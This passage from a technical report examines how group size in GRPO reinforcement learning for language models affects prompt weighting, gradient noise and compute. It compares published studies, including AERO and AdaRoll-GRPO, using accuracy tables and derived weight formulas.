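| 4 | 300,000 | 36.1% | 56.8% |
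| 8 | 600,000 | 36.3% | 55.6% |
| 16 | 1,200,000 | 36.7% | 55.8% |

Accuracy rises slowly with group size, by only 1.2 points from 2 to 16 responses per prompt, while pass@32 is about a point lower at 8 and 16 than at 2 and 4. Differences this small could easily be chance, since each figure averages just three runs. Plyusov and colleagues found a similar but much larger divergence between accuracy and pass@256.

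### How far does the likeness to DPO go?

Wu and colleagues chose groups of two because of a theoretical argument. *Contrastive learning* trains a model by making good examples more likely and bad ones less likely. GRPO does this with right and wrong responses, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does it with preferred and rejected ones. DPO works with a single pair at a time, so they reasoned that GRPO might also work with only two responses per prompt. In their account, a larger group only gives a better estimate of the same contrast.

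For a pair with one right and one wrong answer, and ignoring the division by length, GRPO's update is

½ × [∇log π(right) − ∇log π(wrong)].

DPO's update for a preferred and a rejected response is

β × s × [∇log π(preferred) − ∇log π(rejected)].

β is a constant, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how the policy's probabilities for the two responses have changed relative to the reference policy. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so s is ½ and the two updates for the same pair differ only by the constant β.

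The two methods then diverge. As the policy learns to favour the preferred response, s shrinks. Once β times the change in the log-odds between the two responses reaches 3, s is 0.05, a tenth of its initial value, and the pair has little further effect. GRPO always gives a mixed pair advantages of +1 and −1, but its training slows because mixed pairs become rare. At a pass rate of 95%, fewer than one pair in ten is mixed.

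DPO usually trains on a fixed set of human-labelled pairs, while GRPO samples new responses from the current policy. DPO's formula also includes the reference policy, which GRPO uses only in an optional penalty. The two methods are therefore not equivalent, even though both can be called contrastive. Wu and colleagues' definition of contrastive allows any weights on the good and bad examples, so it also covers REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1.

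The claim that group size affects only estimation conflicts with one of their own propositions. They calculate the average advantage of a response with reward r (1 if right, 0 if wrong) on a prompt with pass rate p:

- G = 2: r − p
- very large G: (r − p)/√(p(1 − p))

The two group sizes have different objectives, because they differ by a factor of 1/√(p(1 − p)), which depends on the prompt's pass rate p. This factor is 2 at a pass rate of 50%, 4.6 at 5% and 10 at 1%, and it is the large-group prompt weight derived earlier. The paper describes it as merely a scaling factor, which is true only for a single prompt.

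Wu and colleagues ran a less extreme comparison, because prompt weights vary less at G = 16 than in the large-group limit. Their formula for GRPO with two samples also omits pairs with zero advantage. Without those pairs, every prompt would contribute a full contrast however rarely it produced a mixed pair, which would give hard prompts far more weight. Elsewhere in the paper, they warn that a faster implementation must still account for pairs with zero advantage.

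### Why a fixed budget has a best group size

Zhou and colleagues treat the choice of group size as an estimation problem, which is correct for mean-centred GRPO. In their error formula, given earlier, a larger group reduces the noise from estimating the baseline but, under a fixed budget, leaves fewer prompts in the batch. The best group size balances these two effects.

In the one-parameter model at a pass rate of 50%, a baseline of exactly 0.5 would remove all the noise, so any noise that remains comes from estimating the baseline. With the leave-one-out baseline, the standard deviation of a single update is 0.25 at G = 2, which is as large as the gradient. It falls to 0.047 at G = 8 and 0.023 at G = 16.

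The formula implies that the best group size does not depend on the total budget or the number of updates. To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, using 1,024 responses per update. They ran each group size from 4 to 128 five times and measured accuracy at several points up to 800 updates. Groups of 32 did best at every checkpoint except the first, but most of the differences between group sizes were not statistically significant.

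The runs differed greatly in how often they repeated training problems. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems. In 800 updates, the runs with G = 4 went through them about 27 times, while those with G = 128 did not finish one pass. The theory assumes that each prompt is newly drawn from an unlimited supply, so it does not account for any effect of repeating problems or missing some altogether.

A second test used a 7-billion-parameter model on the harder MATH problems, with three budgets and one run for each combination. The table gives the final accuracy.

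| Responses per update | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 | G = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.8% | 74.9% | 77.5% | 76.3% | 78.2% | 77.4% |
| 2,048 | 77.0% | 76.8% | 77.0% | 77.9% | 78.2% | 76.7% |
| 4,096 | 76.9% | 77.1% | 77.0% | 76.7% | 77.0% | 77.6% |

The best group size was 64 for the two smaller budgets and 128 for the largest. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the limited supply of problems caused the shift. Chance is at least as plausible, since accuracy in the first row alternately falls and rises as the group grows. With the largest budget, the best and worst group sizes differ in accuracy by less than a point.

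Zhou and colleagues tested only whether the best group size stays the same when the budget or the number of updates changes. They did not estimate c₁ and c₃ and use them to predict a group size, so neither test checks the formula for the best size, √(c₃/c₁).

The formula also does not cover division by the standard deviation. Zhou and colleagues show in an appendix that, with this division, the update behaves like an average over pairs only as G grows without bound, and that in that limit training maximises the arcsine objective. At finite sizes, changing G under original GRPO changes both the error and the quantity being estimated. Zhou and colleagues do not specify whether their training runs used the division. If the runs did, the best size in the tables reflects both effects.

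### Hundreds of samples per prompt

Liu and colleagues started from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with 16 responses per prompt. They continued training it in two ways, one with 16 responses for each of 512 prompts per step and the other with 512 responses for each of 128 prompts. The scores below are average percentages on mathematics, programming and a collection of reasoning puzzles.

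| Training | Further steps | Hours | Maths | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| G = 16 | 225 | 56 | 62.1 | 52.3 | 62.1 |
| G = 16 | 535 | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| G = 512 | 107 | 98 | 62.6 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| G = 512 | 134 | 123 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| G = 512 | 191 | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

In all three areas, training with larger groups gave better results after 98 hours than training with smaller groups did after 134 hours. But the advantage was small, averaging 0.33 percentage points across more than 10,000 test problems after about 140 hours of training each. According to a statistical test, the advantage is very unlikely to come from the choice of test problems, but such a test cannot measure how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

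Prompt weights cannot explain this advantage. Liu and colleagues subtract each group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so their method weights all prompts equally at both group sizes.

Their own explanation concerns the responses that a group misses. They analyse a single choice among many possible tokens, of which some are correct. Let Q be the total probability of the correct tokens. In one update, Q changes in proportion to

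(R₊ − S)(1 − Q)A + (S − R₋)QB + S[QU₋ − (1 − Q)U₊].

R₊ and R₋ are the rewards for correct and wrong tokens, and S is the sum of reward times probability over the sampled tokens. A and B are the sums of the squared probabilities of the sampled correct and sampled wrong tokens, and U₊ and U₋ are the same sums for the unsampled correct and unsampled wrong tokens.

The first two terms are never negative, because raising the scores of sampled correct tokens and lowering the scores of sampled wrong ones can only help. The third can have either sign. When S is positive, the update lowers the scores of all the missed tokens, which does harm if the correct ones among them hold more concentrated probability. Larger groups shrink this term because they miss fewer tokens. A token with a probability of 1% is absent from 85% of groups of 16 but only 0.6% of groups of 512.

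In a simulation with 128,000 tokens, Liu and colleagues found that small groups made some correct tokens less likely, while very large groups did not. In a similar simulation by Plyusov and colleagues, the worst losses came at middle sizes. Both simulations follow a different gradient from GRPO's, as explained earlier. The argument also applies less well to whole responses than to single tokens. A long chain of reasoning almost never occurs twice, so a group of 512 misses nearly all possible chains, just as a group of 16 does.

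Simpler explanations may be enough to account for the difference between the runs with G = 16 and G = 512. Generating more responses at once used the hardware more efficiently, raising output from 36.5 to 72.4 responses per second. The share of responses in usable groups also rose, from 41% to 62%. After similar training times (123 and 134 hours), the runs with G = 512 had trained on about 8.8 million usable responses and those with G = 16 on about 4.4 million. The runs with G = 512 also used a larger batch and a learning rate 2.8 times as high.

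It is unclear how much of the gain came from larger groups and how much from larger batches, because there was no run with 16 responses for each of 4,096 prompts. That run would have had the same batch size and learning rate as the run with 512 responses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they also tested no group sizes between 16 and 512.

Even with 512 attempts per problem, 38% of responses were in silent groups. At that size, a problem with a pass rate of 0.1% would still produce a silent group 60% of the time. The model evidently solved much of the training set either almost always or almost never, and Liu and colleagues suggest that 512 attempts may be too few for some of the harder problems.

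### What average accuracy can reveal

If two group sizes give similar accuracy on a test, the one that needs less compute is good enough for that test, but the two runs may still have optimised different things. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of hard and medium problems. One model solves each hard problem 10% of the time and each medium problem 60% of the time, while another solves them 16% and 54% of the time. Both have an average accuracy of 35%, but pass@8 is 78% for the first model and 88% for the second. An objective that gives more weight to hard prompts could produce this kind of difference without changing average accuracy.

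In the main runs of Wu and colleagues, the accuracy gap between G = 2 and G = 16 could come from prompt weights or from the eightfold difference in the number of responses. Both would hurt groups of two most on hard problems, so the lower share retained on AIME does not distinguish between them.

Pass@k is more informative than accuracy because it depends heavily on problems that the model rarely solves. Wu and colleagues report it for 32 attempts, Plyusov and colleagues for up to 256, and Tajwar and colleagues for their mazes. Zhou and colleagues and Liu and colleagues report only accuracy, although *BroRL* argues for large groups partly because they should raise pass@k. None of these comparisons divides the training problems by initial pass rate and tracks each set separately, which would be the most direct test of the prompt weights.

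Pass@k doesn't measure which correct answers a model gives. Plyusov and colleagues ran the only experiment in the first table that checked whether rare correct solutions became less likely. The opinion-survey experiment described earlier measured the distribution of answers directly, and G had a clear effect on it.

For right-or-wrong rewards, the prompt weights are known exactly, which allows a cleaner experiment. A developer could train with groups of 16 and rescale each prompt's update so that all prompts count equally, as they do at G = 2. The developer could then compare this run with ordinary GRPO at G = 16. At the start of training, both runs would have the same number of prompts, number of responses and frequency of silent groups, so any lasting difference in which problems the model learns to solve would come from the objective. Comparing Dr. GRPO with GRPO is almost this experiment,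 but Dr. GRPO also drops the division by response length, which an experimenter would need to set the same way in both runs.

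## How do practitioners choose the group size, and what reasons do they give?

Most published reasons for choosing a group size are about noise, silent groups or the compute needed to generate responses. Many developers give no reason, and Bay and Yearick wrote in July 2026 that sizes of 8 or 16 are often chosen by convention.

Some newer methods choose the number of responses separately for each prompt, which their designers also describe as a better use of computation. But if the method still divides by the group's standard deviation, two prompts with the same pass rate and different group sizes can have different weights.

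### Why many tests favour about eight

Researchers often justify a group size with an ablation, an experiment that changes one setting and keeps the others fixed. *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to work out where a failed attempt went wrong and retry from that point. *Search-E1* (Liang, Ma and Chen, 2026) trains a model to answer questions with a search engine. *S2-RL* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an image generator to produce a small set of pictures from which another model can learn to label the regions of a scene.

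| Experiment | Score | Small group | Medium group | Large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, ordinary GRPO | Average of five benchmarks | 42.1 (G = 4) | 45.1 (G = 8) | 45.8 (G = 16) |
| Shi and colleagues, R3L | Average of five benchmarks | 49.7 (G = 4) | 53.2 (G = 8) | 53.6 (G = 16) |
| Liang and colleagues | Exactly correct answers, seven benchmarks | 43.1 (G = 3) | 44.0 (G = 5) | 44.1 (G = 8) |
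| Qiu and colleagues | Overlap with the correct regions | 15.0 (G = 4) | 15.4 (G = 8) | 15.5 (G = 16) |

The gains shrink as the groups grow, and researchers give similar reasons for this. Shi and colleagues call eight a "practical sweet spot" that makes normalisation stable without excessive computation. Qiu and colleagues write that the group size determines how accurately the program estimates the baseline. Liang and colleagues note that a group of three often contains only failures or only successes. They chose five responses because going from five to eight took 46% more time for a gain of 0.1 points, and because the methods they compared against used five.

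The evidence for an optimum is weaker than the wording suggests. Shi and colleagues report a GRPO score of 72.0% on simulated household tasks in their main results and 78.0% in the ablation, both with eight responses and the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. This unexplained 6-point gap is larger than the gain on those tasks from using 8 responses instead of 4 (3.8 points) or 16 instead of 8 (0.8 points). In Qiu and colleagues' results, the score rises by 0.09 points from 8 responses to 16, less than half the standard deviation they report for either score.

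These experiments also cannot separate the effects of noise and prompt weighting, because they all divide by the group's standard deviation, which makes a prompt's relative weight depend on G. With right-or-wrong rewards, a prompt with a 5% pass rate counts the same as one with a 50% pass rate at G = 3, but 1.13 times as much at G = 5 and 1.33 times as much at G = 8. By changing the group size, Liang and colleagues therefore changed the objective slightly as well as the number of silent groups, and their average accuracy does not show which change mattered.

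In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, group size affects the reward itself as well as improving the baseline. Each image's reward depends partly on the other images, because it includes a bonus for unusual content that the program calculates after counting the whole current batch and all earlier ones. A larger group adds more images to that count, but the effect probably fades during training as earlier batches accumulate.

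### Published settings

The next table lists these choices with others from earlier in the report and those from three papers not yet discussed. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with PPO. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) and *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) vary the number of responses from prompt to prompt. A blank cell means the authors give no reason for the number.

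| Work | Date | Group size | Rewards divided by | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | 2024 | 64 | Group standard deviation | |
| Wu and colleagues | 2025 | 2 | Group standard deviation | A pair is enough to contrast good and bad |
| Liu and colleagues | 2025 | 512 | Batch standard deviation | Large groups miss fewer correct responses |
| Shi and colleagues | 2026 | 8 | Group standard deviation | Stable normalisation at reasonable cost |
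| Liang and colleagues | 2026 | 5 | Group standard deviation | Fewer silent groups; same size as rival methods |
| Qiu and colleagues | 2026 | 8 or 16 | Group standard deviation | Better baseline, with little gain beyond 8 |
| Tajwar and colleagues | 2026 | 16 in the largest runs | Group mean | More samples bring the objective closer to the log pass rate |
| Zhang and colleagues | February 2026 | 16 on average | Group standard deviation | |
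| Moradi Kalarde and colleagues | October 2026 | 8 on average | Depends on the GRPO variant | Library defaults or an earlier method's settings |
| Wei and colleagues | November 2026 | Up to 16 | Group standard deviation, for language models | Near the best measured gradient direction |

These entries show only what authors reported. A developer may have tested several group sizes without saying so, or may understand how group size affects the objective but not think it worth mentioning.

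Training software can also encourage practitioners to see group size as a way to divide up a fixed number of responses. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues explain that the TRL library divides the total number of responses in a batch by G to get the number of prompts. One of their runs had 32 responses per batch, with eight responses for each of four prompts. Doubling G would have halved the number of prompts and left the number of responses unchanged.

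### AERO: more samples for failures, smaller groups for training

Zhang and colleagues call their method Adaptive Efficient Rollout Optimization, or AERO. It has the same total budget as ordinary GRPO with 16 responses per prompt, but it first draws only eight for each. What happens next depends on how many are correct:

- If none is correct, the program draws two more at a time until one succeeds or the batch's shared budget runs out. After a success, it trains on one correct response and one wrong one.
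- If one, two or three are correct, it keeps them and an equal number of wrong ones.
- If at least half are correct, it keeps all eight, unless every response is correct.
- If a group is still all right or all wrong, it keeps four responses and replaces the group's mean reward with an estimate that is never exactly 0 or 1. The advantages are then no longer zero.

On average, the program trains on about 4.6 responses per prompt. The main saving therefore comes from the update and not from generating text.

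Zhang and colleagues justify the equal numbers of right and wrong responses with an upper bound on the squared length of the gradient. For c correct responses and m wrong ones, the bound contains the factor

c × m / (c + m)².

This factor is 0.109 for one correct and seven wrong responses, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the responses are correct. But a longer gradient isn't necessarily more accurate, because averaging over fewer wrong responses leaves more noise, which also adds length.

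With a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, AERO cut the time per step from 34.3 to 19.1 minutes, and average accuracy was 34.5%, compared with 34.0% for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 48.0%, compared with 46.9% for GRPO. Only the accuracy difference for the 7-billion-parameter model approaches statistical significance (p = 0.05).

With the smaller model, GRPO with half the group size used about as much computation as AERO but scored lower, at 32.1%. AERO's advantage could come from using samples better, weighting prompts differently, or both.

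### Bayes-adaptive allocation: choosing the next prompt to sample

Moradi Kalarde and colleagues' method, AdaRoll-GRPO, decides after every response which prompt to sample next. It starts by treating every pass rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures on a prompt, its estimate of the pass rate is

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

After four failures and no successes, for example, the estimate is 1/6.

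The program works out the best choices before training begins. It scores every possible final record of successes and failures, then works backwards one response at a time. The value of sampling a prompt is the average of the record's value after a success and its value after a failure, weighted by the estimated chance of each. During training, the program looks up the best choice in a table. The table grows very quickly with the number of prompts, so in the example with 32 responses per batch, it covers only four prompts and 16 responses on each of two processors.

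The designer must decide what makes a final record good. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues tested six measures:

- the smallest reward variance of any prompt in the batch
- the sum of the reward variances
- the smallest sum of squared advantages of any prompt
- the sum of squared advantages over all prompts
- the number of prompts with at least one correct response
- whether every prompt has at least one correct response

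They adopted the first because it gave the best result in 6 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. If any prompt in the batch has only right or only wrong responses, the smallest variance is zero, so this measure favours sampling such prompts until they have produced both right and wrong responses.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the squared advantages in a mixed group sum to G, the group size. Maximising the total of squared advantages therefore means putting as many responses as possible into mixed groups, even if those groups already have enough. This is why the program gave one moderately difficult question 32 responses, four times the average, when it used this measure.

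With the smallest-variance measure, AdaRoll-GRPO beat a uniform group size in all 42 comparisons (14 combinations of model and dataset, each with three variants of GRPO). For ordinary GRPO, the gains ranged from 0.15 to 11.2 percentage points. The largest gain was about 19 more correct answers on a test of only about 170 questions.

### Unequal groups change the weights

Suppose a program assigns group sizes before any rewards are available, giving 4 responses to one prompt and 16 to another. If both prompts have a 5% pass rate, original GRPO gives them weights of 1.71 and 3.27, so the second counts 1.91 times as much as the first. If both have a 50% pass rate, the second counts 1.20 times as much.

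These figures assume that the program averages over each prompt's own responses. If it averages over all responses in the batch, the weight of the prompt with 16 responses is four times larger again. That prompt then counts 7.6 times as much as the prompt with 4 responses at a 5% pass rate, and 4.8 times as much at 50%.

Mean-centring alone solves only part of the problem. It scales each prompt's contribution by 1 − 1/G, which weights prompts unequally when G differs between them. Here the factor is 0.75 for one prompt and 0.94 for the other, so the second counts 1.25 times as much. The leave-one-out baseline removes this difference, provided the program averages within each prompt.

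AERO and AdaRoll-GRPO raise a further difficulty because they choose the number of responses after seeing some of the rewards. We can still calculate the weights from Bay and Yearick's identity, in which the group's standard deviation multiplies the contrast between right and wrong responses. The expected value of that contrast is ∇p/(p(1 − p)), so the prompt weight is

average standard deviation of the group's rewards / (p(1 − p)).

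Groups whose responses are all right or all wrong count as zero in this average. If rewards are mean-centred but not divided by their standard deviation, the variance replaces the standard deviation in the formula. Both formulas still hold if the decision to stop sampling depends only on which responses were right.

To illustrate the effect with a simplified rule, suppose the program samples responses to each prompt until it has at least one right and one wrong, up to 16, and trains on all of them. The table gives the weight of a prompt with a 5% pass rate relative to one with a 50% pass rate.

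| Sampling rule | Original GRPO | Mean-centring only |
|---|---|---|
| 8 responses for every prompt | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 16 responses for every prompt | 1.69 | 1.00 |
| Until mixed, at most 16 | 2.31 | 1.89 |

With mean-centring, a fixed group size gives the two prompts equal weight, but this stopping rule almost doubles the weight of the harder prompt relative to the easier one. The leave-one-out baseline reduces that ratio only to 1.60. The rule has the same effect on a prompt with a 95% pass rate, because sampling continues until a rare failure appears.

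Something similar probably happens with AdaRoll-GRPO. In one training step on school arithmetic, the smallest-variance measure gave many questions more than eight responses even though the model had answered them correctly every time. The method's stated purpose is to help with questions too hard for a small group, but it also uses samples on questions that are nearly solved.

### Do these methods correct the weights?

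Neither published algorithm includes a step that restores the weights. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues write that their allocation "does not modify the underlying GRPO objective". This is true of the formula that the program applies to each group, but not in general of the expected update, which also depends on how the program chose the group. Their gains with Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, do not show that the objective is unchanged, because the choice of when to stop can change the weights there too.

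AERO changes the prompt weights more. Suppose each failed prompt can receive up to eight extra responses, the program averages within each prompt, and we exclude groups that still produce no gradient. A prompt with a 5% pass rate then has a weight of 5.9, and one with a 50% pass rate has 1.9. The ratio is about 3.1, compared with 1.69 for ordinary GRPO with 16 responses, and it approaches 5.5 if the shared budget allows unlimited extra attempts.

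If the program instead averages over all the responses it keeps, the ratio falls to about 1.0, and AERO treats hard prompts almost the same as medium ones. Hard prompts lose their extra weight because their trained groups are so small.

AERO also uses groups whose responses all get the same reward, which would otherwise contribute no gradient. It gives every response a negative advantage if the group is all wrong and a positive one if it is all right. On average, both raise the pass rate, so they add weight to prompts with very low or very high pass rates.

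A developer could vary the group size G between prompts without changing the objective by estimating each prompt's difficulty from earlier responses, setting G for that prompt, and then sampling new responses for the update. Using the leave-one-out baseline and averaging within each prompt would keep the prompts equally weighted. The update could not reuse the earlier responses, which would reduce the compute saved.

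### Authors who treat sampling as more than a cost

Some authors, such as Tajwar and colleagues in MaxRL, treat the number of samples as part of the objective. Chen and colleagues correct for unequal group sizes within MaxRL. Orney and colleagues score sets whose size they choose separately from the number of samples.

Other teams avoid most of the problem by not dividing by the group's standard deviation. DeepSeek-V3.2 only subtracts the group mean, and Deng and colleagues use a leave-one-out baseline in their robot training. The usual description of group size as a compute setting is largely right for these methods if all prompts have the same G and each reward depends only on its own response.

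Wei and colleagues' experiments include both situations. They judge a method by how closely its update follows the direction that raises expected reward fastest, so they treat group size as a question of how well that direction is estimated. This view is a good fit for their runs on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, where they focus on GRPO without the division. They explain that dividing can give too much weight to uninformative groups.

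For language models, Wei and colleagues keep the division by the group's standard deviation. In their mathematics experiments, G is the square root of the number of responses per update, up to a maximum of 16. A batch of 4 responses has groups of 2, a batch of 64 has groups of 8, and batches of 256 or more have groups of 16. Across this range, the weight of a prompt with a 5% success rate relative to one with a 50% success rate rises from 1.00 to 1.69. They found that GRPO caught up with PPO as batches grew, but in the mathematics runs with fewer than 256 responses, GRPO's objective also changed with the batch size.
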